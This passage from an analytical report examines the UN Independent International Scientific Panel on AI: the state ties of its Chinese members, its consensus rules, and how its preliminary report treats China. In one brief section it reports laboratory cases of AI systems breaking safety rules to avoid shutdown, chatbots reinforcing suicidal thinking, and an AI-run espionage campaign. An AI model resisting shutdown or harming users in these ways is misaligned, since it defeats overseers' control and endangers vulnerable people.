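- Human rights, information and democracy: additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as well as true ones do.
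- Culture, autonomy and child safety: AI developers serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. Chatbots have reinforced suicidal thinking in vulnerable users.
- Management and governance: independent testing is underdeveloped, and companies still design most of the safety evaluations of their own models.

AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, come up in several of these areas. The members found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. They wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their warning is much closer to Zeng's 2023 warning to the Security Council than the Advisory Body's final report was, though the Panel's members do not adopt his explanation or remedy.

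All of this describes the situation in mid-2026. The benchmark figures extend only to that spring, and the Panel's members called some of their older capability results a lower bound.

### What the report contains about China

The members describe China as the clear second power in AI, well behind the United States in computing power but closer in models. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 elsewhere.

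The American lead is thus five to one in computing power but less than two to one in notable models. Chinese developers may be getting more out of their chips, which would fit Wang's view that existing computers can still yield better models. The difference may also arise because a simple count gives a modest model the same weight as a very large one. The computing figures also leave out any supercomputers that are not publicly known.

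The most favourable mention of China is in a passage on open-source AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits Qwen and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models with giving the field "a powerful impetus", after earlier releases such as Meta's Llama. The same passage lists open models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, so the members do not present openness as uniquely Chinese. They also note that highly capable open models are difficult to control.

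### The Panel's work since July

The members planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with possible others on AI in space, quantum technology, law and finance. Their first brief, issued on 21 September, was instead about the break-in at Hugging Face, and no second brief was known by early December 2026. A brief on AI in space would be directly relevant to Wang's satellite project.

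Also on 21 September, several members spoke at a UN event about recent predictions that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts reject AI 'doomsday' talk"), quotes Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the Panel, who said that stoking fear did not help much. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only reasonably infer, on which experts still disagree. Chen does not quote Wang or Song.

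## How independent the members are and how far they can shape the reports

The UN treats Zeng, Zhang, Wang and Song as individual experts, but all four work for institutions that the Chinese state owns or supports. Members from other countries have similar ties, and the ties alone do not show whether anyone takes instructions from a government. A member who did take instructions would still have to persuade almost forty colleagues to influence a report.

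### Personal capacity and the promise to take no instructions

Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI served in a personal capacity, but the body had few other rules on independence. The terms of reference reprinted in its final report contain no clause on instructions from governments or on conflicts of interest.

The Scientific Panel's members are under stricter rules. They are UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the organisation without joining its staff. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source. Members must also disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The panel also says that the UN does not review or approve their findings.

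The promise covers instructions but not incentives. A scientist whose laboratory depends on state money can guess what officials would like to read, and an executive knows what would help the company. Disclosure addresses these incentives better if people outside the UN can read the declarations, but it is unclear whether they can.

Zeng's record is the best evidence that a Chinese member expresses his own views. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and that May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI, a US research institute that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, lists both signatures in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

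He signed both before he joined the Advisory Body, so they cannot show how he behaved under pressure as a member. But he still spoke about the subject after joining. In March 2024, about halfway through his term, he told an interviewer that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants.

It is less clear whether these views put him at odds with Beijing. MIRI's memo also quotes China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council on the day of Zeng's briefing that people must be able to press the stop button on AI. Chinese officials were evidently worried about losing control too. Zeng went further by supporting a pause, which none of the official statements in the memo asks for.

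There is no known similar example for Zhang, Wang or Song, whose public views mostly fit Chinese policy. This is only weak evidence that they lack independence. Wang, for example, would have good reason to favour open models after a career at Alibaba, whatever the government thought.

### Posts in and around the Chinese state

The case for doubt rests on the other positions that the members hold:

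- **Wang** belongs to the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, China's top political advisory body. It has more than 2,000 members and meets each March alongside the legislature, but it cannot pass laws.
- **Zeng** has been on the science ministry's committee for governing new-generation AI since 2019, and on the AI committee of the national science ethics body since 2020, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on his research group's website.
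- **Song** leads the BRICS working group on computing and AI for China. This is the most direct overlap of the three, because he acts for his country there and for himself on the Scientific Panel.

Zhang's advisory work for the government is harder to pin down. Her best-documented part in Chinese lawmaking is the unofficial scholars' draft.

Wang and Zeng also work together at the World Internet Conference. Its founders include Alibaba, Tencent, two Chinese internet agencies, Wang's Zhejiang Lab and GSMA, the international association of mobile operators. Wang is chief chair of the conference's AI committee. Zeng is a co-chair and leads the committee's programme on safety and governance. According to China Daily (2025), both took part in the committee's meeting in Wuzhen on 6 November 2025. Wang was appointed to the Scientific Panel three months later.

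The committee gives the two men a regular place to agree on positions and gives Chinese agencies a way to hear from them. But it is not simply an arm of the government. It has more than 190 experts, many of its vice-chairs come from companies, and a foreign expert helps lead its work on standards. According to BrainCog, Zeng also has advisory roles outside China, at Oxford, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

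Members from other countries were often closer to power. According to the United Nations membership list, nine of the Advisory Body's 39 members held a post in a government, parliament or court when they joined. They included the chair of South Korea's data protection commission, Singapore's chief AI officer and Spain's secretary of state for AI, Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the body. Neither Zeng nor Zhang held an office like that. The nearest equivalent to Wang's seat was Latifa Al-Abdulkarim's in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, an appointed assembly that advises the king.

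Companies have a stake in the Scientific Panel's work too. Google DeepMind, Joëlle Barral's employer, builds some of the models that the Panel assesses.

The posts are therefore comparable, but the risks of disagreeing with one's government may not be. A German professor can publicly contradict the German government at little risk, while a Chinese professor who contradicts Beijing on a politically sensitive subject may lose funding or a position. The same concern applies to members from several other countries, including Russia and Iran.

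Published declarations of interest would help most in judging how independent the members are, because they would show which posts each member holds and whether Wang still has a financial stake in Alibaba. A list of who nominated whom would also help, since the Secretary-General had to consider governments' candidates. The strongest evidence of independence would be one of the four publicly defending a finding that Beijing had rejected.

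### What governments objected to in February 2026

Two delegations objected when the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, but neither complained about Wang or Song. The United States representative registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

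Ukraine supported the creation of the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. According to the UN summary of the meeting, Ukraine's representative cited the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a possible conflict of interest.

The UN's summary records no objection from any country to either Chinese member. The phrase "as currently constituted" could in principle cover the choice of members, but the UN's summary of the American statement does not mention any individual member.

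This silence is a weak endorsement, because a government that rejects the whole body has little reason to argue about two of its members, and Ukraine had its own reasons to single out Russia. Song would also fail Ukraine's test, since he runs an institute that Shanghai's government supports and so has close links with the state.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US body that watches for such links, seems not to have covered the Panel. Its memo *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026) does not list the Panel in its table of contents, even though the commission updated the memo ten weeks after the vote. The commission was looking mainly for people in leadership posts, which may explain the omission. It also flags membership of groups that carry out "united front" work, the Communist Party's effort to build support outside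 its own ranks, and Wang's political advisory seat would probably count.

### Two members under a consensus rule

Neither body appears to have given any member a veto. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described its final report as a "majority consensus", while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described its preliminary report as a "broad consensus". In both cases, members agreed with the text in general but did not have to endorse every point. Neither report gives the number of members who had to agree to include a passage.

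Two members who disliked a passage could argue against it, but their colleagues could keep it. The two could still sign the report, so a signature is poor evidence of what a member thinks of a particular sentence.

Chinese officials also have less direct control over the Scientific Panel's reports than over the IPCC's climate reports, because governments don't approve the Panel's text line by line. They do approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers that way, which gives each government a chance to weaken the wording.

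The numbers do not favour China either:

| | Advisory Body | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 of 39 | 2 of 40 |
| United States | 3 | 2 |
| Other countries with two members | India, Japan | Germany |

(The table leaves out a member of the Advisory Body whom the UN listed under both Portugal and the Netherlands.) European Union countries have ten seats on the Scientific Panel, and African countries have eight.

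But an active member can have more than one-fortieth of the influence. If each member joined only one of the Panel's seven working groups, a group would have had about six people. In a group that small, an active member can do a lot to decide which studies it cites and what goes into a first draft, even if everyone else can comment later.

The preliminary report shows some signs of the members' influence. A page-long box explains why language models produce fluent text more easily than truthful text, and includes a figure adapted from an article that Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the German members, wrote with a colleague. A warning about authoritarianism cites a paper by the Belgian member, Mark Coeckelbergh.

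A Russian example is more awkward. The report praises an unnamed health assistant that reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The source is a trade-press article about a product from the health business of Sber, a Russian state-owned bank. If Sber was the bank that Ukraine's delegate had in mind, this is the kind of conflict he warned about, although nobody outside the Panel knows who proposed the example.

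None of the 386 references lists Wang or Song as an author. Wang's history with Alibaba makes the praise for Qwen the obvious passage to question, but Qwen is so widely used that a competent group with no Chinese members would probably have mentioned it too.

### Capacity-building as a test of influence

China publicly supports the Scientific Panel. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma called the resolution that created the Panel a significant step forward. He wanted developing countries to have more say, the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, and governments to avoid stretching the idea of national security too far. At the vote in February 2026, China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

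The preliminary report goes some way towards that. In one of its eight main sections on the evidence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that countries differ in their capacity to influence AI's development as well as in their access to AI. The panel divides that capacity into infrastructure, talent and governance, and suggests regional AI residencies, joint doctoral programmes and the secondment of technical staff to regulators. Capacity-building is prominent in the report, but it is not one of the seven areas around which the members organised their findings.

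Even a closer match would prove little about Wang and Song, because so many others want the same thing. At the vote, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. The part of the speech that the UN reported does not use the term "capacity-building", but the aim is much the same. Besides the two members from China, seventeen of the Panel's members are nationals of Group of 77 countries, and they could have raised the subject themselves.

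The idea was also well established before the Panel existed. Two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the training network and the global fund, were about capacity. In July 2024, two months before the Advisory Body's report came out, China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which governments adopted by consensus. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji of Fudan University set out this history in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* ("Global AI governance with the UN as the 'main channel'", 2026).

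A better test is to look for requests that come mainly from China, and there the match is poor. Ma promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body that China had proposed in July 2025. The preliminary report does not mention it. The Panel's members call a UN platform for talks between governments, AI developers and scientists "one promising option", complementary to existing venues, which is much weaker than calling the UN the main channel. (Jiang and Jiang give that slogan a softer meaning, in which the UN connects other institutions without controlling them. The Panel's wording is easier to square with that version.)

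The members come closer to Beijing's concerns in one sentence, where they write that wider access to computing power would reduce the "coercive power" of withdrawing it. A Chinese official could read that as criticism of American export controls, but so could anyone in a country that rents its computing from abroad.

### Passages that Beijing might not welcome

Jiang and Jiang argue that the UN reaches consensus by sacrificing depth on sensitive subjects. They are writing about negotiations between governments, and their main example is the exclusion of military AI. The experts' preliminary report does include some passages that embarrass a powerful country, though in general terms. Such passages should be missing if the experts had made the same trade-off.

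The summary warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". A later passage on the same risk cites Coeckelbergh's paper on "technofascism" and a book on "technofeudalism" by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Judging by their titles, both works mainly criticise large technology companies. The warning is therefore at least as uncomfortable for US technology companies as for the Chinese government, even though the phrase on its own sounds like a reference to states such as China. That it stayed in the summary is weak evidence that the Chinese members lost an argument.

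*State media control influences large language models*, a study published in *Nature* in 2026, is a better example. It appears twice in the list of references. Reference 138 supports the general point that governments should deal with the systems that make disinformation profitable and persuasive as well as with individual posts. Reference 246 supports the specific finding, from 37 countries, that language models rate a country more favourably where the state has tighter control of the media. The Panel's members add that governments now have a stronger incentive to use such control to shape what AI systems write.

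The finding is directly relevant to China, which has some of the world's tightest media controls, but the report does not name China there. It also does not name China when it describes how AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, or when it cites Anthropic's account of an AI-run espionage campaign, which the company had attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The members were just as discreet about other countries, so these omissions are weak evidence of Wang's or Song's influence. They describe robocalls that used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming Joe Biden or the United States in the text. Leaving out names looks like a general habit of UN drafting. The sensitive passages do show that two Chinese members either accepted these findings or could not keep them out.

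The citation of Zeng's AGILE Index is no better evidence of Chinese influence. The members cite the index once, as reference 365, in the passage on missing measurements. They do not repeat its ranking of countries, and Zeng was not on the Panel to press for it.

Drafts of the Panel's reports would largely show how far its Chinese members had shaped them. The IPCC publishes its drafts with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see who asked for a change and whether it was made. Similar records from the Panel, with a list of each working group's members, would show whether Wang or Song had worked on the passages about open models or state media. Recorded dissent would show where they disagreed with the majority. At the vote in February, the United Kingdom's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences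 of opinion. It is unclear whether they have done so.
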